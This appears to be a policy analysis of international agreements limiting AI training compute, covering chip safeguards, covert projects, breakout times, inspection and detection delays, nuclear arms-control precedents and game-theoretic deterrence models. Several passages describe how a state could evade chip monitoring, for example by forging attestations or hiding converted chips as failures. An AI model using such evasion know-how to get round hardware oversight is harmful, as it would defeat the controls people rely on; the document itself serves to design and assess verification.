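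These models were small. If the largest used the customary 20 tokens per parameter, its training took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/500 of the strictest limit above. The experiments are almost two years old and do not show how much efficiency a run of 10^26 FLOP would lose by being split across sites. But slow links between sites are no longer a good reason to assume that large-scale training has to happen in one place.

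The speed of this route depends mainly on the number of chips and the efficiency lost to slow links. Its scale depends on how many sites the state can supply and staff without being noticed. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100s would equal the cluster in the worked example, and each might look unremarkable from above. But every site needs chips, electricity and people who know something about it. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 40 per cent for ten sites and over 99 per cent for a hundred. One exposed site would not necessarily reveal the rest, but a state cannot keep making a project safer by splitting it across more sites.

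### A covert project with half a per cent of the world's chips

The most developed account of such a project is in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) that describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. The group works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and they recommend the agreement rather than predict it. In a supplement on covert projects, their median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. One member of the group thinks the figure would be similar for the United States, but has studied that case less closely.

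Half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data is about 100,000, the same number as in the worked example. By the start of 2029, the scenario has a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents, of which half a per cent would be a million. The branch of the scenario that follows a covert project gives it about 500,000. The run-time formula, again with 16-bit training and 40 per cent utilisation, gives these times:

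| Covert project | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s (0.5% of the traced and untraced stock) | 7 hours | 29 days | 292 days |
| 500,000 H100s (the scenario's covert project) | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1 million H100s (0.5% of the scenario's 2029 stock) | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

Yet in the scenario the covert project needs more than ten years. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, although the agreement began in 2030, when ordinary companies were about a year away. The reader asked why a year of work should take the project so long, especially since it could read all the AI research that the agreement makes public.

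A member of the group replied that computing power is a key driver of AI progress, and the covert project has very little. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has. Each run in the table is a single calculation of a known size, whereas a project aiming at superintelligence has to make discoveries through many experiments. That explains much of the difference between 58 days and more than a decade.

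This only partly answers the reader. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work would take the project 200 years, so the estimate already assumes a lot of outside help. One member of the group estimated that 38 per cent of AI progress would leak to covert projects in usable form if all research were public, compared with 7 per cent under strict secrecy. Estimates of how long the project would take are likely to depend heavily on guesses like these.

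Another critic thought the project would have trouble lasting so long, because AI chips probably wear out after about five years. A project cut off from new supplies would lose most of its computing power well before 2044. This is a good objection to a 14-year plan, but not to a ten-month training run.

The decade is therefore an estimate of how long a small project would need to invent superintelligence. It offers little reassurance to governments whose agreement sets a FLOP limit, because even the smallest project in the table could exceed any of the proposed limits within a year. One member of the group estimated a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project would overtake the agreement, or come close enough to force the other side to act.

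### Which route is fastest

In the first years of an agreement, a major AI power could almost certainly train fastest on the unguarded chips it already has. These are already in working data centres, and there are enough of them to complete a 10^27 run within months. A state with few chips of its own would have to rely on diversion. During this period, making the safeguard on new chips harder to break would hardly change breakout time.

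Once most chips are guarded, the fastest way to train without breaking a safeguard depends on what happened to the older, unguarded ones. If they are still running outside any control, using them remains the fastest route. If governments have retired, locked or closely monitored them, the best alternative is probably a hidden stock that the state set aside before guarded production began. For a small training run, using a few thousand such chips would be faster than spending two years trying to break a safeguard.

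Defeating the safeguard becomes more attractive for long runs, because only the guarded stock is large enough to finish them quickly. With 100,000 hidden chips, a 10^27 run takes 292 days. A state with a million guarded chips could finish the same run in 171 days if its laboratory work were already done, even if it converted the chips one by one. If the laboratory work would take another two years, using the hidden chips would be much faster. Secret chip production is probably the slowest route in either case, unless the state has spent years building the factories openly.

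## Detecting a breakout and responding in time

Whichever route a state takes, other governments can stop it only if they discover the breakout and act before the run finishes. They have enough time if:

Visible breakout time > detection delay + response delay

Detection delay is the time between the first act others could detect and a finding they believe. Response delay is the time between that finding and when a countermeasure takes effect. The response window is visible breakout time minus response delay. If the finding comes after this window, the countermeasure will take effect too late.

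The table gives the response window for the worked example's 100,000 chips, assuming that others could in principle detect the start of conversion or, after a fleet-wide defeat, the start of the run.

| Breakout | Visible breakout time | Window if the response takes 7 days | If it takes 30 days | If it takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, fleet-wide defeat | 7 hours | None | None | None |
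| 10^26 FLOP, fleet-wide defeat | 29 days | 22 days | None | None |
| 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 chips a day | 54 days | 47 days | 24 days | None |
| 10^27 FLOP, fleet-wide defeat | 292 days | 285 days | 262 days | 202 days |
| 10^27 FLOP, 2,000 chips a day | 317 days | 310 days | 287 days | 227 days |

"None" means that the response would come too late even if governments knew about the breakout from its first minute.

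### What nuclear inspectors and negotiators required

The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and one to three weeks for pure compounds such as uranium oxide. Material in spent fuel would take one to three months, and uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent would take three to twelve months. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency's rule is to detect a diversion within roughly the same time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

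This rule may leave no time for a response. A state that diverted material the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready when the inspectors returned. The IAEA relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying. An agreement on chips would have to subtract the response time from the breakout time when setting the inspection schedule. If a breakout takes 54 days and the response takes 30, inspectors have to visit at least every 24 days, and more often if they need time to analyse what they find.

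In the 1970s, American officials called an arms treaty with the Soviet Union adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. An earlier Congressional Research Service report (1982) distinguished monitoring, which is collecting data, from verification, which is deciding how significant the data are and what response they require.

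The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons applied these distinctions. During the negotiations, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) reported that both American political parties broadly accepted timely detection of significant violations as a minimum standard, but agreed less on which violations were significant.

That disagreement was still unresolved when the Senate considered the treaty. Intelligence agencies could count missiles in silos with virtual certainty, but they could not confirm or refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought hidden missiles would matter little, but declined to say how many would matter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) that it would have preferred to know that number before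 the agencies described how Russia might cheat. Without a number set beforehand, officials can too easily decide that whatever they cannot detect is unimportant.

Governments could calculate such a number for chips by dividing the size of a prohibited run by the time they need to detect and stop it. If they need 180 days, about 160 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before they were stopped. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 16,000 chips, and a run of 10^27 about 160,000. If inspectors could not account for 5,000 chips, that would be an emergency under a limit of 10^24 FLOP but a minor discrepancy under a limit of 10^27.

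Timely detection also did not guarantee a response. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to lack either the weapons or the political will to answer Soviet violations. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested keeping hedges ready, such as permitted weapons research and factories able to build more than the treaty allowed. Such preparations shorten the response delay, and a party to a chip agreement could similarly keep a training team and its software ready. The last treaty in the START series expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

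### What others could detect

Each sign of a breakout has its own delay and its own innocent explanations. The delays in this table are rough judgements, since no such inspection system exists yet.

| Sign | What determines the delay | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop sending attestations | Reporting interval, perhaps hours or days | Network or power failure |
| Damaged enclosures | Time until the next inspection | Repairs, damage in transit |
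| Chips missing from a register | Time until the next count | Loss, theft, scrapping |
| Computation nobody can account for | Time needed to check the records | Poor record-keeping |
| Unusual power use | Hours to notice, much longer to interpret | Permitted work |
| Reports from informants or spies | Unpredictable | Error or deception |

Missing attestations are the fastest sign of a breakout, but a state that can forge attestations can keep sending them. Governments therefore also need evidence from outside the chip.

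Inspectors looking for broken enclosures can work with small samples. If a state has altered 1 per cent of its chips, a random check of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including an altered one, and a check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. In the worked example, the state alters 1 per cent of its chips in half a day, so the detection delay depends mainly on how long the inspectors take to arrive, not on how many chips they examine.

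Random checks require inspectors to know which chips exist and where they are. In *Part III* of their series on flexHEG, the sealed-enclosure design, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international chip register backed by inspections. Chips would record when they were switched on and off, and owners would have to explain any gaps. This would make it harder to take chips out of service secretly. Tamper-resistant cameras could watch the clusters between visits, and failed chips would go to a trusted facility to be destroyed.

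Inspectors could also check how the chips spend their time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre declares its work and inspectors rerun parts of it on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then tries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

This works better when the limit is higher. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use 80 per cent of them, which is too much for any owner to explain as an accounting error, and a run of 10^26 would use 8 per cent. A run of 10^24 would use only 0.08 per cent, so detecting it would require almost perfect accounts.

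Power use is less informative. Satellites or meters can show that a data centre is busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could distinguish prohibited training from permitted work if a state tried to disguise the training. They are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can reveal almost any kind of violation. A large project needs many skilled people, and if well-known researchers disappear from public work, that may be a clue. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for such disappearances, front companies and unexplained buildings.

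### False alarms and plausible excuses

A government that detects something suspicious has to convince others, and perhaps itself, that it has found a breakout. The Congressional Research Service describes this judgement as essentially political. Analysts combine incomplete evidence, and leaders then decide whether it shows a violation and whether the violation matters.

False alarms make inspectors cautious. If they visit 200 data centres every month and 1 per cent of visits produce a false alarm, they will get 24 false alarms a year. If a real breakout happens once a decade, only about one alarm in 240 is real. Inspectors could require a second, independent sign before announcing a finding. If that sign were equally reliable, false alarms would fall to about one every four years. But waiting another month for it would use up more than half of a 54-day breakout.

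Ordinary chip failures can also hide conversions. At the rate of interruptions Meta had while training Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 a day. If each interruption took one chip out of service, a state converting 2,000 chips a day would stand out at once, but one that converted ten a day and reported them as failures might not. After three years it would have about 11,000 converted chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine months. Requiring owners to hand over failed chips for destruction would largely remove this excuse.

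States can use the same trick against nuclear inspectors. Measurements are never exact at plants that process material in bulk, so a state can hide a diversion in what the IAEA calls "material unaccounted for". It can also borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Borrowing chips would be harder if each chip had a unique key and inspectors counted the chips at several sites at once.

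Aarne and Petrie discuss a "missing chips problem", in which a government moves chips to a secret data centre and claims that they are lost. The excuse is plausible only if some chips really go missing. One remedy is to stop issuing operating licences for chips reported lost. This harms only dishonest owners, because honest ones no longer have the chips. It works well if the safeguard is intact, but does nothing about chips on which the government has already defeated it.

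Governments can also take time to make their evidence public. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that confronting the Soviet Union with a violation might reveal how the United States had detected it. A government may therefore be convinced months before it can persuade anyone else. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, and the White House did not publicly describe the evidence until April 2008. This delay may not stop one convinced government from attacking, but it holds up international sanctions, which require other governments to be convinced too.

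The parties could shorten arguments over whether a state has committed a violation by agreeing on rules in advance. For example, they could count refusing an inspection for more than a few days as a violation, whatever the excuse. The Office of Technology Assessment treated frequent and unjustified obstruction as a warning sign, though not as proof. A strict rule would sometimes punish a state for an accident, so it would suit mild and reversible responses better than an attack.

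### How fast the responses work

A government's quickest response could be to restart its own training programme. If the agreement only monitors chips, a government that has kept a team ready could begin within days. This offsets the breakout but does not stop it, and the other state keeps a lead roughly equal to the detection delay plus the time the restart takes. The response still works after the other state has copied its model, because it does not depend on taking the model away.

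The value of a restart depends on which danger governments fear. A second run may restore the balance if they fear falling behind a rival, but it adds to the danger if they fear that any such run could produce an AI nobody can control. A government might also hesitate to carry out its threat to restart, which affects how well the threat deters.

Withholding operating licences takes effect when the current ones expire, which is within a week if licences last a week. This stops a state that has broken the rules, for instance by moving chips to a secret site, but has left the chips' safeguards intact. It does not stop chips that have already been converted. In the worked example, a state whose remaining licences expired on day 10 would have 20,000 converted chips and 80,000 idle ones. The run would continue on schedule because it did not depend on the licensed chips.

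A licensing system that major powers would accept may not restrain them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that disabling a country's chips would require all of those states to withhold a licence. This protects countries from abuse of the system, but any of those states could break the agreement and license its own chips.

Cutting off supplies works more slowly, because a ban on selling new chips, spare parts or chipmaking equipment leaves the state with everything it already has. Such a ban would barely affect a training run lasting a few months. It becomes more useful after the run, because the state can copy the model freely but needs chips to run each copy and to train a successor.

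Sanctions have to convince the state's leaders that continuing the run is not worth the harm from sanctions. Even the automatic "snapback" in the Iran deal allowed 30 days between a complaint and the return of UN sanctions, and economic damage takes longer to build up. Sanctions might persuade a government to abandon a ten-month run, but are probably too slow to stop a one-month run. Once the model exists, they can at most win concessions on its use, because a government that promised to delete the model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

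Sabotage or an attack can stop a run directly. Governments need time to plan and approve such an operation, but cutting a data centre's power or bombing it may then take only hours. A cyberattack may need months of preparation, but an agency could do that work before any breakout. These methods work much better against a few large sites than against many small or hidden ones. They also risk war, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

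Because the state keeps any copies of the model it has saved, an attack after the training run can only reduce the number of chips available to use it. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training, so an attacker would have to destroy much more than the original data centre to make the model useless.

The responses most likely to stop a run therefore also carry the highest risk of starting a war. Withholding licences would be a useful exception if the safeguards were intact, but a breakout on guarded chips usually begins with defeating those safeguards.

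### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Aarne and Petrie argue that, between two rival powers, enforcement by the chips themselves may be less stable than monitoring, even though it may look safer. They compare a verification agreement, in which chips report their use but can still run anything, with an agreement in which the chips block prohibited work.

Their argument rests on a simple model. Two states can keep to an agreement or race to build better AI. The value of keeping to it is set at 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state does better by keeping to the agreement if:

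value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first to defect has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity. They also concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defection somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

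The type of agreement affects the chance that the first to defect wins. Under verification alone, neither side's chips are restricted, so the other side can start its own run as soon as it detects the defection. The defector gains only a small lead, and its chance of winning stays near 50 per cent. Under enforcement, a state may have spent years secretly learning to defeat the rules. When it uses that knowledge, its rival's chips stay restricted until the rival learns to do the same.

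In the worked example, each side has 100,000 chips and detection takes 30 days. Under verification, the defector can complete about 10^26 FLOP before its rival begins. Under enforcement, a rival that needed two years to break the safeguards on its own chips would still be trying when the defector finished a run of 10^27 FLOP.

The defector could even use the safeguard against its rival. If every party has to sign flexHEG's regular updates, a state that has removed the restrictions on its own chips can veto any update that would lift its rival's. It could also refuse to sign any updates, so that its rival's chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring fewer signatures for updates that only extend the existing rules, which would keep the rival's chips running but still restricted.

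A state that breaks out gains the largest advantage when it can defeat the safeguards on its whole fleet of chips at once. If it has to alter each chip by hand, its lead grows slowly and others have more time to notice. But Aarne and Petrie think designers would struggle to rule out a software flaw that disables the safeguards on huge numbers of chips simultaneously. An enforced agreement also gives each side a reason to prepare its own attack as insurance, which makes both more capable of a breakout.

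A weakness of verification is that all the chips are immediately available for prohibited work if the agreement fails. Aarne and Petrie warn that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous. In their model, this danger also discourages defection, since both sides know such a race would follow.

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for very fast and decisive harm. If a state could cause a catastrophe or gain an unbeatable advantage by briefly breaking the rules, the ability to restart would be useless, and rules in the chips would be the more stable choice. With verification close to real time, the state would have to do this within hours, which they wrote in April 2025 "does not, currently, appear particularly plausible".

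The exception becomes much wider if detection is slow. A state that moves chips to a hidden site may have months before others conclude that it has broken out. With verification alone, it can start a prohibited run on those chips immediately, whereas enforcement would require it to defeat the chips' safeguards first. Aarne and Petrie agree that enforcement makes diversion much harder. Their argument for verification is therefore strong when others notice a defection quickly, but considerably weaker when the defection is hidden.

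### Would an agreed release solve the problem?

The parties could try to combine the two by agreeing on a way to lift the rules after a breakout. The injured side's chips would then be free of the rules within days, and the defector would keep only a small lead.

The difficulty is deciding who can order the release. If all parties must agree, the defector will refuse. If a majority is enough, other states could outvote the defector, but if there are only two blocs, any majority must include the defector's. A neutral panel could decide, but rival powers may not trust one, and it would have to settle the same disputes over evidence that delay other responses. Spies would also target the release key, because whoever stole it could unlock every chip it covered.

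Each side could instead have the right to release its own chips after public notice. Nobody would need to prove a violation, and the chips could broadcast the countdown. Any party could then leave the agreement, but not suddenly or secretly. However, a defector that has already freed its chips keeps training while its rival waits out the notice period. In the worked example, 14 days' notice would give the defector another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

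Aarne and Petrie mention something similar for a different purpose. Owners could bind their chips to a rule for a limited time to reassure others about the near future. If both sides renewed such commitments every two weeks, a state that discovered a breakout could stop renewing and have its chips free within two weeks, without needing permission or a master key.

An arrangement like this would probably remove most of the defector's extra advantage if its rival noticed the breakout. However, the chips would no longer enforce the agreement indefinitely. They would guarantee a short warning before open defection. If unrenewed commitments expired only after a public announcement, secretly diverted chips would still be harder to use. The design would also need protection against a state forging the announcement.

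### Data centres within a rival's reach

Under Plan A, the agreement that the *AI 2040* scenario recommends, the United States and China would choose sites for new data centres with the agreement's possible failure in mind. The United States would put its new computing capacity in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each side would destroy its chips before the other could seize them.

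The designers want computing capacity to keep growing under the agreement, partly because safer methods of building AI may need more of it. But each new chip would also make a race faster if the agreement failed, and the plan responds to this problem. One member of the group estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

The location is meant to make destruction the obvious choice. An American data centre in Mongolia would be almost impossible to defend against China, so the United States would have little reason to fight for it and a strong reason not to leave it intact. If the sites were farther from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, one might capture and hold them, or both might leave the chips intact. Under Plan A, neither side would have to bomb anything, and each would fall back on an agreed stock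 of stored chips, smaller than the combined total and roughly proportional to the balance before the agreement.

Destroying the chips would be much faster than sanctions, and unlike a restart, it would stop runs at the sites. But it only works if the owner can do it before the rival's troops arrive. A system that can destroy the chips in minutes could also be set off by accident, by a hacker or by a false report. A slower system with more checks would be safer in peacetime but easier to capture. Plan A's supporters accept that the destruction has to be reliable.

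Another objection is that each side would keep valuable property within easy reach of its rival. China could threaten the American data centres in Mongolia during a dispute unrelated to AI. In a crisis, both governments might also act on weaker evidence because they feared losing their chips first. The threat would be mutual, but the side that depended more on its foreign data centres would be more vulnerable. Mongolia and Canada would have to accept the risk of becoming targets.

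Destroying the data centres would not recover models that their owners had already copied home, and it would not affect the stored chips. Even 100,000 stored H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so the parties would need to keep those stocks very small or guard them as carefully as the data centres abroad.

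## How much deterrence a longer response window buys

A government deciding whether to break out does not know whether others will notice in time, so it has to weigh what it would gain if they didn't against what it would lose if they did. A longer response window makes timely discovery more likely and so lowers the expected gain from trying. The window can therefore have value even if nobody ever stops a breakout, because a government that expects to gain too little won't attempt one.

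Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a government would gain 10 points if an attempt to break it succeeded and lose 20 if inspectors discovered the attempt in time. An attempt is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of timely discovery is below a third. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each month, they have a 27 per cent chance of noticing within a three-month window and a 34 per cent chance within a four-month window. The extra month is therefore enough to deter the government, even though an attempt would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

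The IAEA has noted that its deterrent, the risk of early detection, matters in very few cases, if any. An agreement between rivals racing to build AI would probably depend much more on this deterrent.

### When keeping an agreement beats racing

The simple model that Aarne and Petrie used to compare verification with enforcement puts this choice into a formula. Keeping the agreement is better than being the first to defect if:

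U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, relative to keeping the agreement. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first to defect wins. The left side is the expected value of defecting, since losing and catastrophe count as 0.

With Aarne and Petrie's inputs of 1.5 and 0.1, the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. The table gives this threshold for other inputs.

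| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Always stable |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 29% | 40% |

The length of the response window affects only P(W|D), the defector's chance of winning. If the rival noticed at once and joined the race, each side would have roughly an even chance. So if defection is worthwhile even with a less than 50 per cent chance of winning, instant detection could not make the agreement stable. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, that is the case once winning is worth more than 2.2 times as much as the agreement.

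Where detection can deter defection, how likely it must be depends heavily on the value of winning. Suppose the defector is certain to win if the rival notices too late, and has an even chance otherwise. In Aarne and Petrie's example, where winning is worth 1.5, deterrence then requires a 52 per cent chance that the rival notices in time. If winning were worth 2, it would require an 89 per cent chance.

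The figure of 1.5 is a compromise between two views of what governments want. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if governments valued every additional unit of territory and resources equally, and near 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they have. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous. Both inputs are reasonable guesses, but a government that mainly wanted to expand would fall in the lower rows of the table.

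The threshold also depends on assigning a value of 0 to losing the race. If losing were worth 0.5, because the loser survived with reduced influence, the threshold in Aarne and Petrie's example would fall from 74 to 61 per cent.

They also state that once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chances of winning. This appears to be a slip, because the condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 4, P(doom) must exceed 75 per cent, not 25 per cent.

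Some researchers think governments overestimate the value of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Aarne and Petrie's condition is a test of whether the race is a trust dilemma. These arguments may well be right, but deterrence depends on what the governments believe. Even in a trust dilemma, a government that expects its rival to defect does better by defecting too.

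### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's November 2026 model explicitly includes the response window. It describes a pause in AI development between two countries, not chips with safeguards, and its payoffs are assumptions. It is mainly useful for showing how time, monitoring and temptation depend on one another.

In the model, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it secretly continued. Catching up takes longer than the original gap because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the follower gains fewer of these as the gap closes. The six and 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the model derives the 81 per cent from them.

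The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Its window, w, is therefore the catch-up time minus its restart time, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader.

Each country can end up in one of four situations:

| Payoff | What happens | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
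| T | It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R | Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S | It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, or 2 each if they share it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Gan says the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the other national inputs illustrative.

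Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes this by making a secret advance risky. The monitoring rate, m, is the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of none within w months is e^(−mw). The cheating country then gets T. If a finding arrives in time, the other country restarts and both get R. Cheating does not pay if:

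e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides gives e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R. Taking logarithms then gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. With Gan's payoffs, it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires 0.0319 findings a month, or one about every 31 months on average.

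Monitoring also costs money, and each country will pay only if the agreement still leaves it better off than a race. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m. The gain from cooperating is C − R, or 1.5, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

The two limits meet at a window of 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Growing compute shortens the window during a pause, so an agreement can start above the critical window and later fall below it.

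The critical window is only as reliable as the inputs used to calculate it. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the window to 3.45 months, and doubling the cost raises it to 13.79 months, which is too long for the agreement to start. If the leader would get 60 per cent of strategic control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, and the critical window rises to 11.15 months. Doubling the value of control raises the window only to about 8.9 months, because control also makes cooperation more valuable than a race.

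More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for at Gan's baseline cost but would be affordable at half that cost.

### Deterrence when most attempts would succeed

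At 0.0319 findings a month, inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts within the 12-month window, and the other 68 per cent would succeed. Deterrence still holds because a country loses more than twice as much if it is caught as it gains if it succeeds. Success raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while discovery reduces it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. A 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7 and a 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5 cancel out.

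The 68 per cent shows how little protection the agreement offers if the payoffs Gan assumes are wrong. A leader who valued control more than Gan assumes, or who was sure of escaping detection, might attempt a breakout and would probably succeed. Under the assumed payoffs, a country has no reason to try, so the figure is not a forecast of how often breakouts would succeed.

Governments may therefore want a lower success rate than deterrence alone requires. If they will tolerate a success rate of β, they need:

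m ≥ ln(1/β) ÷ w

| Tolerated success rate | Findings a month with a 12-month window | Window needed at the most both will pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 7 months |
| 50% | 0.058 | 12.5 months |
| 25% | 0.116 | 25 months |
| 10% | 0.192 | 41 months |

Reducing the success rate to 10 per cent takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. With a 12-month window and Gan's costs, the countries would not pay for enough monitoring to reduce it even to 50 per cent. An agreement can therefore deter two governments that weigh costs and benefits but still be a poor defence against a reckless one.

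Punishment after a successful breakout could help deter cheating, but in Gan's game a finding that comes too late has no effect on the cheating country. If later sanctions lowered its payoff from success by 0.4, to 2.8, the critical window would fall to 3.3 months. Sanctions that are too slow to stop a training run may therefore still discourage one, provided the government expects them and does not think its new AI would protect it from them.

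### Whether the other side would really restart

Deterrence in this model depends on the belief that a country that discovers a breakout will restart its own programme. Restarting is the better choice only if R is greater than S. Writing p₁ for the risk of catastrophe when one country advances and p₂ for the risk when both do, Gan's condition is:

(1 − p₂) × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + (p₂ − p₁) × value of survival

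The left side is the strategic position the country can expect to recover, allowing for the chance of catastrophe. The right side is what it gives up and risks to recover it. With Gan's inputs, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible.

The leader's threat to race stops being credible if a race is dangerous enough. The AI Futures Project's scenario, on which Gan based the physical part of the model, implies an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race. The left side is then only 0.4, less than the development cost alone, so the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

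With the other inputs unchanged, the threat fails once the risk in a race exceeds 53 per cent. When the risk is low, the countries gain less by avoiding a race, so monitoring is worth less to them. When Gan reduces the risk to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement is worth keeping for only about three days.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for high risks. It models two firms that can each slow down to let safety research keep up, but see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival can react. At low risk, restraint fails however short the delay is. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is below a critical length. At high risk, restraint can last however long the delay is, because neither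 firm wants to race even if its rival would not react.

The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's model exposes a firm that races alone to the same kind of catastrophe as two firms racing together, whereas Gan's main example makes a lone breakout much safer than a race. If a government thought a lone breakout carried more than a 34 per cent risk, its payoff from success would fall below 2.5 and it would have no reason to cheat. High risk therefore undermines deterrence when governments fear a race but think they could safely advance alone.

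Governments may also disagree about the risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state will pause even while its rival races if it thinks losing control of AI would be costly enough. If both states think so, neither needs a threat from the other to pause. But in a case they call "Subversion", the leading state pauses out of fear and the lagging state, which has a different chance of winning, uses the pause to catch up. A government that publicly stresses the dangers of AI may therefore make its own threat to restart less believable.

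A government could respond without restarting, by cutting off power to the rival's data centres or attacking them. Such a threat might be credible even if a race would be suicidal. Gan's game excludes these responses, and a calculation that included them would have to count the risk that they lead to war.

### When a safeguard's delay counts

For guarded chips, the response window for a breakout takes the place of the follower's catch-up time in the deterrence condition. A safeguard lengthens that window only if others can detect the effort to defeat it.

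Engineers who protect nuclear sites count delay only from the moment an intruder is detected. A presentation by Sandia (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, states the rule as "there is no delay without detection". Guards have to arrive within the delay that remains after detection. A thinner wall behind a working sensor therefore gives them more time than a thick wall that an intruder can cut through unobserved, which gives them none.

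Like the unobserved wall, secret laboratory work to defeat a chip safeguard may discourage a breakout by adding cost and uncertainty, but it adds nothing to the response window, w. Converting the chips adds to w if inspectors can see them going out of service.

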